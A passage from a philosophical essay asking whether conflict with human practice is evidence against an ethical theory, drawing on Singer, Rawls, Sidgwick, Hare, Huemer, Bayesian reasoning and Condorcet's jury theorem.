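# Does conflict with current human practice count as evidence against an ethical theory?

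## What is being asked when a theory and human practice disagree?

An ethical theory is a systematic account of what makes actions right or wrong. Many ethical theories imply that most people are wrong in something they do, allow or believe. Critics often treat this as a reason to doubt the theory, while defenders reply that the people may be mistaken. Who is right depends partly on what "practice" means, since a theory can conflict with people's conduct, their institutions or their moral views while agreeing with the other two. It also depends on what would make a moral theory true.

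*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972), a much-taught article on famine relief, shows how the dispute usually goes. By November 1971 at least nine million people had fled war, a cyclone and poverty in East Bengal (now Bangladesh), and most of them were living in camps in India. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries had a duty to help them. He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and adds the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He thinks this strong version is correct, but says his argument needs only a weaker one, that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning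 ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death.

Almost everybody agrees that we should save the child drowning in the pond. The disagreement starts because Singer's principle makes no exception for distance, or for cases where many others could help. A person might reason that £5 from everyone would cover the refugees' needs, that nobody has to give more than anyone else in the same position, and that he therefore owes only £5. Singer replies that this works only if everyone does give £5, and they don't. On his view, a person who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when the money could have kept someone from starving, does something wrong. Most people would call the donation charity, which is good to give but not wrong to withhold, whereas Singer calls it a duty. On the strong version of his principle, the duty continues until giving more would cause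 the giver and his dependents as much suffering as it relieved.

### How Singer answers the charge of revisionism

One objection to Singer's conclusion is that it revises ordinary morality too drastically. People condemn thieves but not neighbours who buy a new car instead of giving to famine relief. Singer replies that he did not set out to describe how people judge, and that how they judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject the principle or find a faulty step in the argument.

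Singer also considers why ordinary judgement draws the line between duty and charity where it does. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had suggested that strict duties serve to rule out conduct that would make life together intolerable. A society cannot last if its members kill and rob each other, but it can last if they ignore foreigners. Singer accepts this as a possible explanation of the line, but not as a justification for it.

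A related objection is that the principle demands too much, since it would have people working full time to relieve suffering. Singer accepts this implication and takes it as a criticism of ordinary standards of behaviour. He says that few people will do everything they ought to do, because most are self-interested to some degree, but that it would hardly be honest to treat this failure as evidence that they have no such duty.

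Singer then quotes Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance he owes, by natural right, to the poor. The quotation is for readers who still suspect that a conclusion so far from what everyone "thinks and has always thought" must rest on an error somewhere. The more natural reading is that Singer concedes that a conclusion no one in any age had found credible would be suspect, and is showing that his is not like that. He may only want to reassure readers, but if people's judgements had no bearing at all, he could have dismissed their suspicion in a line. The concession is limited, since it requires only that a theory not be wildly out of line with the whole history of moral thought, rather than with present Western opinion.

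The quotation is weak evidence. It comes from one theologian, who reasons from a natural order set up by divine providence, a premise that is not part of Singer's argument. It also states doctrine, which doesn't show how medieval landowners treated the hungry or what they privately thought they owed them.

### Four things that can conflict with a theory

Behaviour is what people actually do. In *Living High and Letting Die*, the American philosopher Peter Unger (1996), who defends a conclusion close to Singer's, cites figures he obtained from the US Committee for UNICEF, which raises money for the United Nations children's fund. During 1993 the committee wrote to more than four million Americans, chosen because their records showed they were more likely than average to respond to humanitarian appeals. A little under 1% of the recipients of each mailing gave anything.

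Institutions are the rules and organisations people live under, such as governments. Singer notes that Britain had sent the refugees £14.75 million, more than most countries had, while its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. All donors together had given about £65 million, but keeping the refugees alive for a year would take an estimated £464 million. A government budget results from bargaining and habit as well as moral views, so it is a poor guide to what citizens would say is right if asked.

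What they would say is moral opinion, and it is less uniform than the critics of Singer's article tend to assume. Joshua Greene (2013), in *Deep Pragmatism*, a Harvard psychologist with a background in philosophy, describes an experiment that he ran with his student Jay Musen. Some participants imagined holidaying in a hillside cottage in a poor country when a typhoon devastates the coast below; they can help by donating to a relief effort. Others imagined sitting at home while a friend in the cottage shows them the same scene by smartphone, and they can donate just as easily. Singer (2016), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a book that reprints the article with a new preface, gives the results: 68% of the first group said they would have an obligation to donate, and 34% of the second. So a majority sided with Singer about the near victims, and a sizeable minority did so about the distant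 ones. (The question was only whether there is an obligation to help. Few of those respondents need have agreed that it runs as far as Singer thinks.)

Greene takes physical distance to be the cause. Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*, ran five experiments and found that distance makes no difference when separated from factors that usually accompany it, such as less direct information, weaker group ties and less effective help. The dispute matters more for psychology than for Singer's purposes, because he would deny that the directness of someone's information changes what is right, just as he denies that distance does.

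Opinion also varies with age and country. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, asked 406 American adults and children aged five to nine whether strangers would have to help one another. Children of about six were more inclined to say yes than eight-year-olds or adults, and the researchers conclude that people come to deny obligations to distant others relatively late in development. They also cite a survey in which students in India acknowledged a greater responsibility to donate bone marrow than American students did. They warn that behaviour and emotions often fail to match moral judgements, which is a good reason to keep UNICEF's figures separate from Greene's.

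Considered judgements are the moral judgements people make calmly, with the relevant information and without an obvious personal stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) treats them as the phenomena that a moral theory has to account for, roughly as a scientific theory has to account for observations. A quick answer to a questionnaire may not qualify, and it can be hard to tell what does. Unger describes people who learn for the first time how cheaply they could save a child's life. For a while they think not giving is seriously wrong, but once the thought is familiar they think it is quite all right. They have had more time to consider the later view, but by then they also have a record of not giving to defend.

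Anyone who says that a theory "conflicts with practice" has to say which part of practice they mean. Singer's theory conflicts with most people's behaviour, the budgets of rich states, and majority opinion about distant victims. But it agrees with majority opinion about near victims, and with nearly everyone's judgement that one should save the child in the pond. An egoist theory, on which each person should serve only his own interests, would fit how people respond to UNICEF appeals but contradict what almost everybody thinks about the pond.

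Singer relies on one part of human practice to criticize another. In the 2016 preface, he says that the article began by appealing to an evolved reaction to the drowning child, then used reasoning to show that the differences between the two cases do not justify different verdicts. Whether a theorist may keep some judgements and discard others in this way is a question for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit.

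### Principles, norms and rules for daily decisions

Human practice can also conflict with either a theory's basic principles or its derived norms. Within the theory, a basic principle applies in all circumstances and derives from no other principle. A derived norm follows from a basic principle together with facts about people and their situation, so it can change when those facts change, even if the principle stays the same.

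Singer's treatment of distance is an example. He allows that people may once have had good reason to help the poor of their own town first, because they knew what those neighbours needed and could get it to them. "Help those nearby first" was a derived norm, and on his account people kept it after fast transport and expert relief workers had removed the reason for it. Derived norms can also depend on the price of saving a life. Singer used to compare that price with the price of an expensive pair of shoes, but he now calls the comparison a mistake, citing the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of $3,340 per life saved. The correction changes the estimate of how much good a given sum does, but it doesn't change the principle.

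Other people's behaviour is also one of the facts that determine what a theory requires. If many others have already given, less remains to be done, and each later donor owes less. Practice can matter to a theory in this way without being evidence for or against it.

Because of this layering, a practice that seems to conflict with a theory may follow from it. Critics often object that an impartial morality would forbid parents to favour their own children. The philosopher Marcia Baron, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that these critics confuse two levels of justification. An impartial principle can support a partial norm, for instance if children do best when particular adults look after them. In a later postscript, Singer similarly accepts that people may do well to take primary responsibility for their own lives, but calls this "not a moral ultimate, but a secondary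 principle", which rests on the limits of human altruism. He thinks it does not take priority when people are starving.

There is a further difference between a standard of rightness, which settles whether an act is right, and a decision rule, which a person follows in choosing what to do. On classical utilitarianism the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Someone who tried to calculate that before every choice would waste time and make errors, and even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of the doctrine, did not want people to apply the principle of utility in every case. Which rule works best is then an empirical question, and the answer may vary from one setting to another. A woman who visits a sick friend out of affection, with no thought of the general happiness, breaks no utilitarian standard. (Not every consequentialist accepts the separation. For some, trying to bring about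 the best outcome is itself what makes an act right.)

When Singer wrote the article, he and his wife were giving a tenth of their income to Oxfam, a British relief charity. A tenth is a sensible decision rule because it is easy to remember and check. But it almost certainly falls short of his strong principle, which by his own account would leave a donor almost as poor as a Bengali refugee.

A further question is what a society should demand of its members. Urmson, and Henry Sidgwick before him, argued that if a moral code demanded far more than ordinary people can manage, they would stop following any of it, including the ban on murder. Singer doubts this, because what people can bring themselves to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. He adds that the argument is only about what to require of others, not what each person ought to do. If he is right about that, the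 custom of not blaming people who give nothing could be good policy even though they act wrongly.

### Evidence and proof

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. No survey can change whether an argument is valid, so Singer's remark about validity is correct. But a critic who is more confident that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true can reasonably infer that some premise is false, even without knowing which. The critic is then claiming to have evidence against the theory, not to have disproved it.

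Evidence is whatever raises or lowers the probability of a claim. "Probability" here means how confident a person should be in the claim, given their information. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the earlier odds on the theory by this ratio gives the new odds.

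Some invented numbers show why the kind of practice matters. Suppose a person thinks Singer's theory is 50% likely to be true, then learns that hardly anyone gives. Selfishness would make this very likely even if the theory were true, say 98%, and it might be 99% likely if the theory were false. The ratio of these likelihoods is about 0.99, so the person's confidence drops from 50% to 49.7%, which illustrates Singer's point about non-compliance. Suppose the same person instead learns that most well-informed people with nothing at stake reject the duty on reflection, and thinks this is 30% likely if the theory is true and 80% likely if it is false. The ratio is then 0.375, and the person's confidence falls to about 27%.

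The dispute is over the 30%. Greene suggests that human moral reactions took shape in small groups, where concern for one's own side helped people to survive and concern for distant strangers did not. This is a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold a belief without appealing to its truth. If it is right, people would probably deny duties to distant strangers whether or not they had them, and the ratio moves back towards one. Greene admits that he cannot prove the ordinary judgement wrong, but he finds his own reading more plausible. The same history presumably produced the strong reaction to the drowning child, so Singer needs a further reason to trust that reaction.

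### What "true" can mean

All of this assumes that a moral theory can be true or false, and philosophers disagree about what that involves. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. On their view, Singer's principle could be true even if every human being rejected it, and people's judgements are evidence only to the extent that people can detect moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this way of theorising the "natural model" because it treats intuitions as clues to truths that people discover. Antirealists deny that there are such independent truths. Error theorists, who are antirealists, think that moral claims are meant to describe such truths and are all false because there are none. For them, any theory on which some acts are wrong is already false, so conflict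 with practice cannot make it less probable. Expressivists, who are also antirealists, think that moral statements express attitudes, so calling a theory true is roughly endorsing it. A clash with one's other attitudes is then a reason to reconsider that endorsement.

Constructivists, whom some philosophers class with the antirealists, keep a fuller notion of truth. For them a moral theory is true if it would result from a suitable process of reasoning, which on many versions starts from people's own judgements. In Dworkin's similar "constructive model", intuitions are parts of the structure that the theorist is building rather than observations of something outside it. If a theory contradicted every considered judgement that survived such a process, a constructivist of this sort would have to call it false, whereas a realist could call it improbable but possibly true. Neither would have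 to say the same about a theory that conflicted only with a practice, such as the British aid budget.

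## Should a theory be tested against people's moral judgements?

Anyone who assesses a moral theory has to start from some moral claim, because facts about what exists or what people want do not by themselves imply that anybody ought to do anything. The moral claims people are surest of are often judgements about cases. Most people are more confident that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than that any moral theory is true, so they would give up a theory that permitted it. Even Singer, whose conclusions are unpopular, began with a judgement that nearly everyone shares, that we ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond.

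### How reflective equilibrium works

The philosopher John Rawls turned this way of arguing into a method, first in a 1951 article and then in his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He modelled it on how scientists test theories against observations. The theorist begins by collecting considered judgements. The philosopher Tersman writes in *Fresh Air?* (2007) that Rawls seems in 1951 to have meant only judgements about particular, real cases, but that by 1971 he also admitted general judgements and judgements about imagined cases.

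The theorist then looks for the principles that best fit these judgements. The fit will be imperfect, so he either changes a principle or gives up a judgement, preferably one he has independent reason to doubt. He repeats this until the principles and judgements agree.

If he considers nothing else, the result is a narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach a wide one, he also considers background theories, such as theories of what persons are or what purpose morality serves in a society. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, requires these theories to support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgements it has to match. Otherwise the theorist would be counting the same evidence twice. A principle with such support can survive conflict with many judgements, so a wide equilibrium can end up much further from ordinary opinion than a narrow one.

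### The surgeon and the five patients

Suppose five patients will die unless they receive transplants. A healthy man comes in for a check-up, and his organs would save all five. The surgeon could kill him painlessly, and nobody would ever find out. According to act-utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best consequences, so the surgeon ought to kill him. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, even after reflection, and their judgement counts against the theory.

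A theorist might respond by adopting the principle that one may never kill one person to save others. This forbids the surgeon from killing his visitor, but it conflicts with a different judgement. In the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's variant of a case that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say the bystander should throw the switch. The theorist might then try a narrower principle, that one may not use a person as a means of saving others. The surgeon uses his visitor, but the bystander has no use for the man on the side track and would be glad if he weren't there. The narrower principle also fits most people's judgement that one should not push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if that is the only way to stop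 it.

By now the principle has a fair amount of support, and the theorist can use it to reject a judgement. Suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting a large man lying on the loop will stop the trolley. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, reports that most people would still throw the switch, although this uses the man as a means. Some philosophers conclude that the principle is wrong. But someone who trusts it enough could conclude that most people are mistaken about the loop.

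A utilitarian can do the same to the judgement about the surgeon. Her principle fits people's judgements about the switch and the loop, and she can say that nobody has found a convincing difference between those cases and the surgeon's. She can also explain why people misjudge the surgeon's case. In real hospitals such killings would be discovered and patients would stay away, so her theory supports a strict derived norm against killing patients. People then apply that norm to an imaginary case where the reasons for it are absent. If they find this explanation convincing, the principle overturns the judgement.

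Makin (2012), who rejects the whole procedure, complains that philosophers confirm a rule by its match with intuitions and then use the rule to overrule the "aberrant" ones. This does seem somewhat selective. Singer makes a similar complaint when he says that scientists may not discard an observation unless they can give some account of what went wrong with it. The utilitarian's story about hospitals is an attempt at such an account, without which she would just be preferring her principle to the conflicting intuition.

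### What Sidgwick wanted from common sense

Rawls believed that Henry Sidgwick had already used this method in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick goes through the rules of common-sense morality and later argues that utilitarianism explains and completes them. Rawls thought Sidgwick was using this fit to justify utilitarianism. In a 1974 article, Singer replied that Sidgwick rests his case on self-evident principles and brings in common sense to persuade the people who believe in it. This would make the appeal to common sense an ad hominem argument in the legitimate sense that it starts from what the listener already accepts, whether or not the speaker regards it as evidence. A clash with common sense would then weaken Sidgwick's case for utilitarianism on Rawls's reading, but on Singer's it would only make people harder to persuade.

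Singer was not entirely consistent about this, since he also wrote that common sense could support our intuitions to some extent. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010) defends the stricter reading, on which common sense is no evidence at all. Sidgwick sets four conditions for accepting a principle as self-evident. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem evident on careful reflection, it must be consistent with the other principles one accepts, and nobody may dissent from it unless one has reason to think the dissenter more likely to be wrong. The rules of common sense fail these conditions because everybody assents to them while they are vague, but the agreement disappears once someone makes them precise. For example, people agree that promises bind, but not on whether a promise obtained by deception does. Sidgwick thinks the conditions are met by the principle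 that the good of any one individual is no more important, "from the point of view [...] of the Universe", than the good of any other.

Sidgwick then needs a way to reach readers who do not find this evident. Skelton gives the example of Zelda, who believes that one should avoid causing pain to rational beings. Amy asks her why the badness of pain should depend on whether the creature feeling it is rational, and Zelda comes to accept that all pain is to be avoided. Her earlier belief led her to the wider principle, but that principle does not depend on it. Sidgwick treats the rules of common-sense morality in the same way. He holds that utilitarianism justifies them, so it would be circular for him to use them as evidence for utilitarianism.

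Skelton's reading fits the text well, but the condition about dissent makes other people's judgements relevant again. Skelton says that for Sidgwick disagreement can lower one's confidence in a principle, while agreement appears to have no evidential value. This cannot be right as a claim about probability. A person's confidence before asking others is the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If hearing "no" would lower it, hearing "yes" must raise it, though perhaps only slightly. Sidgwick's condition concerns dissent from the principle itself, but a person who condemns the surgeon, and sees that Sidgwick's principles together imply otherwise, does dissent from at least one of them. Skelton remarks that Sidgwick hardly checks whether other people accept his own principles, especially the one that happiness is the only ultimate good.

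### Hare on upbringing

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought it was a mistake to test theories against common judgements, a method he called "the argument from received opinion" in a 1971 essay. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) argues that our intuitions are the product of our upbringing and past decisions, and that we can always ask whether the upbringing was a good one. He says that consulting our intuitions to find out would be arguing in a circle.

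He wants people to keep their intuitions. Children can learn only fairly simple principles, and adults need principles general enough to cover situations that are never quite alike. A person without such principles would be like a driver who has to work out at every moment how to use the steering wheel and the brake. Firm principles also guard against special pleading, because people easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie will do a lot of good and little harm.

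In one of Hare's examples, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage, and he lies when the guards ask what is in the trunk. He is quite sure that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and he says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. His guilt shows that he was brought up well, not that the lie is wrong.

The surgeon invites the same treatment. A doctor who could think about killing a patient without horror would be dangerous, and a utilitarian should want doctors to feel that horror. So people would condemn the surgeon even if utilitarianism were true. Suppose someone thinks act-utilitarianism is 50% likely to be true and then learns that nearly everyone condemns the surgeon. If he agrees with Hare, he may think this was 90% likely if the theory is true and 95% likely if it is false, and his confidence will drop only to about 49%. But perhaps he thinks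 that if the theory were true, most people would have seen past their horror on reflection. If he puts the first figure at 20% instead, his confidence drops to about 17%. (The figures are invented, but the disagreement is a real one.)

Hare needs another way to test a theory, which he calls critical thinking, and the only intuitions it uses are linguistic ones about what moral words mean. Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must, as a matter of logic, be prepared to say the same of every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which he is in each of the other people's positions. According to Hare, nobody could accept a judgement on those terms unless it did the best, on balance, for everyone involved, and an act-utilitarian would make the same judgements. If he is right, utilitarianism needs no support from ordinary judgements and can be used to correct them.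 Hare (1999), in *Essays on Bioethics*, accordingly says of abortion that what matters is which intuitions we ought to have, and that it is futile to appeal to those we happen to have.

Hare's derivation of utilitarianism is the weakest part of his argument. Someone who condemns the surgeon can consistently condemn every exactly similar surgeon, including one who could have saved him. To reach utilitarianism, he would also have to add up the interests of everyone involved and go by the total, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "ought" could oblige him to do that. If the claim that he should is a moral one, Hare's premises include a moral judgement after all.

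The charge of circularity is also weaker than it looks. A theorist can't use an intuition to confirm itself, but can check it against other intuitions, as one can check a thermometer against other thermometers. But this check is only useful if the intuitions don't all share the same fault, and Singer thinks that many of them do.

### Singer on evolution and the brain

Singer traces moral intuitions back beyond upbringing to natural selection. Genes that lead social mammals to favour close relatives tend to spread. So do genes for returning favours, as when monkeys pick parasites off one another and attack those who don't take their turn. Singer thinks human ideas of fairness, cheating and punishment could have grown out of this. He concludes that we have less reason to trust the intuitions that evolved in this way, and he calls it a fallacy to infer that whatever evolved is right.

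Singer also takes work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to show that people usually reach a moral verdict first and then rationalize it. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said at once that it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story ruled out both, and still said it was wrong.

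Greene, working at Princeton, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to track people's brain activity as they judged the trolley cases. He suspected that the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional response, and that the thought of throwing a switch does not. He therefore predicted more activity in areas associated with emotion when people judged "personal" cases, such as the footbridge, than when they judged "impersonal" ones, such as the switch. He also predicted that the minority who approved of pushing would take longer to answer, because they had to overcome the emotion. Singer reports that the results confirmed both predictions, and that people who approved of acts like pushing showed more activity in areas associated with cognition.

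Singer called the results preliminary, and some have not held up well. In 2009 the psychologist Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harmful act and people said no very quickly. This weakens Singer's argument, because the slow answers were his main evidence that some people reason their way past an emotion. His evolutionary argument doesn't depend on the response times, but it is more speculative.

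Singer argues that for most of human history people could kill each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a simple weapon, so they evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence but not to throwing switches. He sees no moral difference between killing in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing in a way that became possible only in the last two hundred years. He concludes that there is probably no morally relevant difference between the footbridge and switch cases, and that philosophers should stop looking for principles to justify treating them differently. He also sees little point in fitting a theory to judgements with such a history.

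Tersman argues that Singer confuses explaining why someone holds a belief with explaining why it is true. The history of human violence may explain why people judge pushing the man differently from flipping the switch, but some other difference, such as using a man as a means, may still make them right to do so. Singer can draw the weaker conclusion that people would have distinguished the two cases whether or not a relevant difference exists, which would make his explanation a debunking one.

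Tersman compares it with a murder trial. After the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme was shot dead in 1986, his widow picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, and a court convicted him mainly on her evidence. The appeal court acquitted him. The widow had learned beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and the other men in the line-up were police officers. She may still have been right, but she might well have picked him even if he were innocent, so her identification was poor evidence.

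One could also argue that emotion distorts moral judgement, much as drink distorts the judgement of a man who says he has seen a UFO. Tersman finds this less convincing, because a person without any empathy might fail to notice whose interests are at stake. And if emotion does distort judgement, a follower of Rawls can stop treating the affected judgements as considered ones. Singer anticipates that reply and says that reflective equilibrium becomes "close to vacuous" if it allows people to throw out all their ordinary judgements. Tersman answers that it would still be a controversial account of what justifies moral beliefs, because it would still deny, for example, that some beliefs are justified independently of how they fit with the rest. He seems right, but one cannot use a method that permits any outcome to decide how much a conflict with a given judgement should count. To decide that,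 one has to look at where the judgement comes from.

### Does the argument spare Singer's own principles?

Singer acknowledges that he still needs some moral premises. He keeps the claim that five deaths are worse than one and Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally. He suggests that these are "rational" intuitions, and he doubts that they evolved, because natural selection does not favour animals that care about strangers merely as members of their species.

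Tersman replies that non-evolutionary explanations can also debunk a belief. Early Christians taught that love should extend beyond one's own family and people. In a Roman Empire whose people had different gods and languages, that teaching met a social need, which helps explain why Christianity spread. Centuries of Christian influence could then have made it easy for a Victorian like Sidgwick to find it self-evident that everyone's good matters equally. Singer can hardly object to explanations of this sort, since he uses the Christian past to cast doubt on common views about abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia.

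Tersman also gives a non-religious explanation. People are averse to pain, so they call their own pain bad. They like to be consistent and cannot find a relevant difference between their own pain and other people's, so they conclude that all pain matters equally. This explanation is less damaging than the one about Christianity, because in it people reason well from their starting point. But they still start from a moral judgement, and natural selection would have made them averse to pain whether or not pain is bad.

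So if an intuition loses all its weight as soon as someone can explain it without assuming that it is true, Singer's principles lose theirs too, and utilitarianism is left without support. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to dismiss ordinary judgements wholesale and keep his own theory. It does nothing to show that ordinary judgements are reliable. Tersman himself suspects that no moral belief is formed in a way that indicates its truth. In that case, he says, even a perfectly coherent moral theory would be like a coherent account of someone's childhood built on memories that came from wishful thinking. (Constructivists have less to fear here, because they do not think that moral judgements have to track independent facts in the first place.)

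### Trusting some judgements more than others

Although the American philosopher Michael Huemer is a moral realist who believes that all moral knowledge rests on intuition, he accepts much of what the debunkers say in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008). Evolution gives us no reason to distrust our eyes, because accurate beliefs about predators help an animal to survive. But moral beliefs mostly affect which goals an animal pursues, and natural selection favours goals that lead to offspring, whether or not they are good. Culture, emotion and self-interest also bias moral beliefs.

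Huemer thinks we can correct for these biases because we know roughly how they distort our intuitions. He would distrust intuitions that favour oneself, the customs of one's own society, or behaviour likely to spread one's genes. He would also give little weight to any single intuition and look for a large body of them that fit together. Discovering that an intuition has a suspect origin removes a reason to believe it without giving us a reason to believe the opposite.

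Huemer argues that coherence can help even when most intuitions are wrong. He imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Four give different registration numbers for the getaway car, and the other two agree on a fifth. That number is probably correct, although most of the witnesses were wrong. If a registration number has six characters, each a letter or a digit, there are 36⁶ possible numbers, or about 2.2 billion. Six witnesses make fifteen pairs, so the probability that any two would agree by guessing is about one in 145 million.

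The detective's inference depends on the witnesses not having talked to each other. People of the same species who grew up in the same society are more like witnesses who discussed the car before the police arrived. Their agreement may only show that they influenced each other. We therefore have to rely mostly on Huemer's screening, and coherence can add support only among the intuitions that survive it.

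Huemer thinks that judgements about particular cases, and mid-level rules such as the one against adultery, are especially open to emotional and cultural bias. Very abstract principles are less open to it, but people tend to accept them after thinking only of typical examples. For instance, people may accept that an event would not have happened without its cause until they consider two assassins who fire at the same man. The first bullet kills him, but the second would have done so if the first assassin had not fired. The principle that the right act is always the one with the best consequences may appeal to people for the same reason, since it sounds plausible until they consider a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one for his organs.

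Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral judgements can fit together but are not themselves judgements that something is good or bad. One is that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. He uses it to challenge the common belief that one may not harm a person merely to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose one act costs Ann one unit of well-being and gives Ben two, and another costs Ben one unit and gives Ann two. If the common belief is right, each act may be wrong. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben each one unit better off, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that.

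Defenders of the common belief can reject the formal principle, say that doing both acts really is wrong, or say that the harm in one act stops being objectionable when the other act makes up for it. The last answer seems natural, and Huemer leaves the matter open. The argument might not apply to the surgeon case anyway, because the surgeon's victim gets nothing back.

A stricter filter would admit only judgements that almost everyone who understands the issue shares. This is appealing because scientists, too, try to explain observations that anyone with the right equipment can repeat. A bare majority would not be enough, since majorities can change within a decade, as the American one did on same-sex marriage. But the filter would allow a few dissenters if there were a good explanation of their error. It would exclude the judgement about the footbridge, since a sizeable minority would push.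 The judgement about the surgeon might pass, and a utilitarian would then have to explain it away. But many of the judgements that pass most easily are too weak to help us choose between theories. Nearly everyone agrees that it is sometimes wrong to kill and that people should sometimes keep their agreements, but every theory that anyone takes seriously implies the same.

### From judgements to behaviour and institutions

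Considered judgements have whatever weight they have because of the conditions under which people make them. Behaviour and institutions usually do not meet those conditions. People act in a hurry, in their own interest or out of habit, and they live under rules that few of them chose. A critic who uses a practice as evidence against a theory therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the practice reflects what informed people with nothing to gain from it would think.

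Sometimes that premise is reasonable. Huemer notes that many societies have accepted infanticide, polygamy and slavery. He grants that this does not directly prove anything about people's intuitions, but he thinks members of those societies very likely had different intuitions from ours, since they would hardly have persisted in practices that struck them as wrong. This inference is weak for slavery. The people who maintained slavery profited from it, so their approval, even if sincere, would not qualify as a considered judgement. We also cannot infer from slavery's survival what the slaves, who were members of those societies too, thought of it.

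## How much should conflict with an established practice count?

Even a practice that nobody has thought about carefully can be evidence against a theory, provided that people would probably have settled on something else if the theory were true. The size of the effect depends on the likelihood ratio, by which one multiplies the odds on the theory. This is Bayes' rule, and the usual names for the odds before and after are "prior" and "posterior":

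posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a reader in 1869 is considering the theory that neither sex should have legal authority over the other. Leaving aside what societies actually do, she gives it a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. Her society gives husbands authority over their wives, which conflicts with the theory. She thinks there was an 80% chance of such a conflict if the theory is false. Her conclusion depends on how likely she thinks the conflict would be if the theory were true.

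| How good a guide practice is | Chance of conflict if the theory is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.125 | about 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.625 | about 0.21 |
| Worthless | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 |

In the top row, she believes that societies rarely adopt a practice like this one when it is wrong, so the conflict nearly refutes the theory. In the bottom row, she believes that men would have put themselves in charge whether or not they had any right to, so she learns nothing from the practice.

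She also has to avoid counting the practice twice. If the theory seemed unlikely to her at the start because she grew up among obedient wives, her 0.3 already includes some of the evidence, so she should lower it by less than the full amount.

### Ten societies or one?

People who defend an old practice usually point out that nearly every society has had it. Suppose the reader thinks each society gets moral questions right only five times in nine. The chance that a given society's practice conflicts with the theory is then 4/9 if the theory is true and 5/9 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. A single conflict lowers her confidence from 0.30 to about 0.26. If ten societies arrived at the practice independently, she multiplies her odds by 0.8 ten times, and her confidence falls to about 0.04, slightly lower than after a conflict with the one good guide in the table.

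But the ten societies may all have copied the practice from one ancestor without thinking about it. They would then have it whether or not it was right, so only the ancestor's choice is evidence, and her confidence stays near 0.26. If the ten descend from three ancestors that chose the practice independently, her confidence falls to about 0.18. She should therefore count independent origins rather than societies, though the origins of most old customs are hard to trace.

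The French mathematician Condorcet proved a related result, known as his jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right five times in nine, the majority is right about 87% of the time in a group of 101 and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001. If each voter is right only four times in nine, the majority in the larger group is almost certainly wrong.

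The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters may not be independent even if they do not influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, they will tend to make the same mistake. Societies that never met may likewise share a cause of error, such as a bias in human psychology.

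A common cause also limits how much one can learn from additional societies. Suppose the influences all societies share lead them towards the truth on 70% of moral questions and away from it on the other 30%. The majority would then be right only 70% of the time, even with an unlimited number of societies. If that majority goes against the theory, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.7, so the reader's confidence can fall from 0.30 to no lower than about 0.16, however many of these societies she considers.

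Holding the shared influences fixed would make any remaining agreement independent, but Condorcet's theorem would then require people to be right more often than not even when those influences mislead them, which is hardly plausible. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of the theorem's conditions.

None of this requires moral realism. The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some constructivists can supply one, if a society has settled the moral facts before the vote. Someone who thinks that the practice makes something right can't use the theorem, because there is then no independent answer for the practice to be evidence of.

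### Mill's conditions

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill describes what would make a practice a good guide. English law at the time placed wives under their husbands' authority and kept women out of Parliament and most professions. Mill wanted "perfect equality" instead, so he had to answer the objection that almost all of humanity had always lived otherwise.

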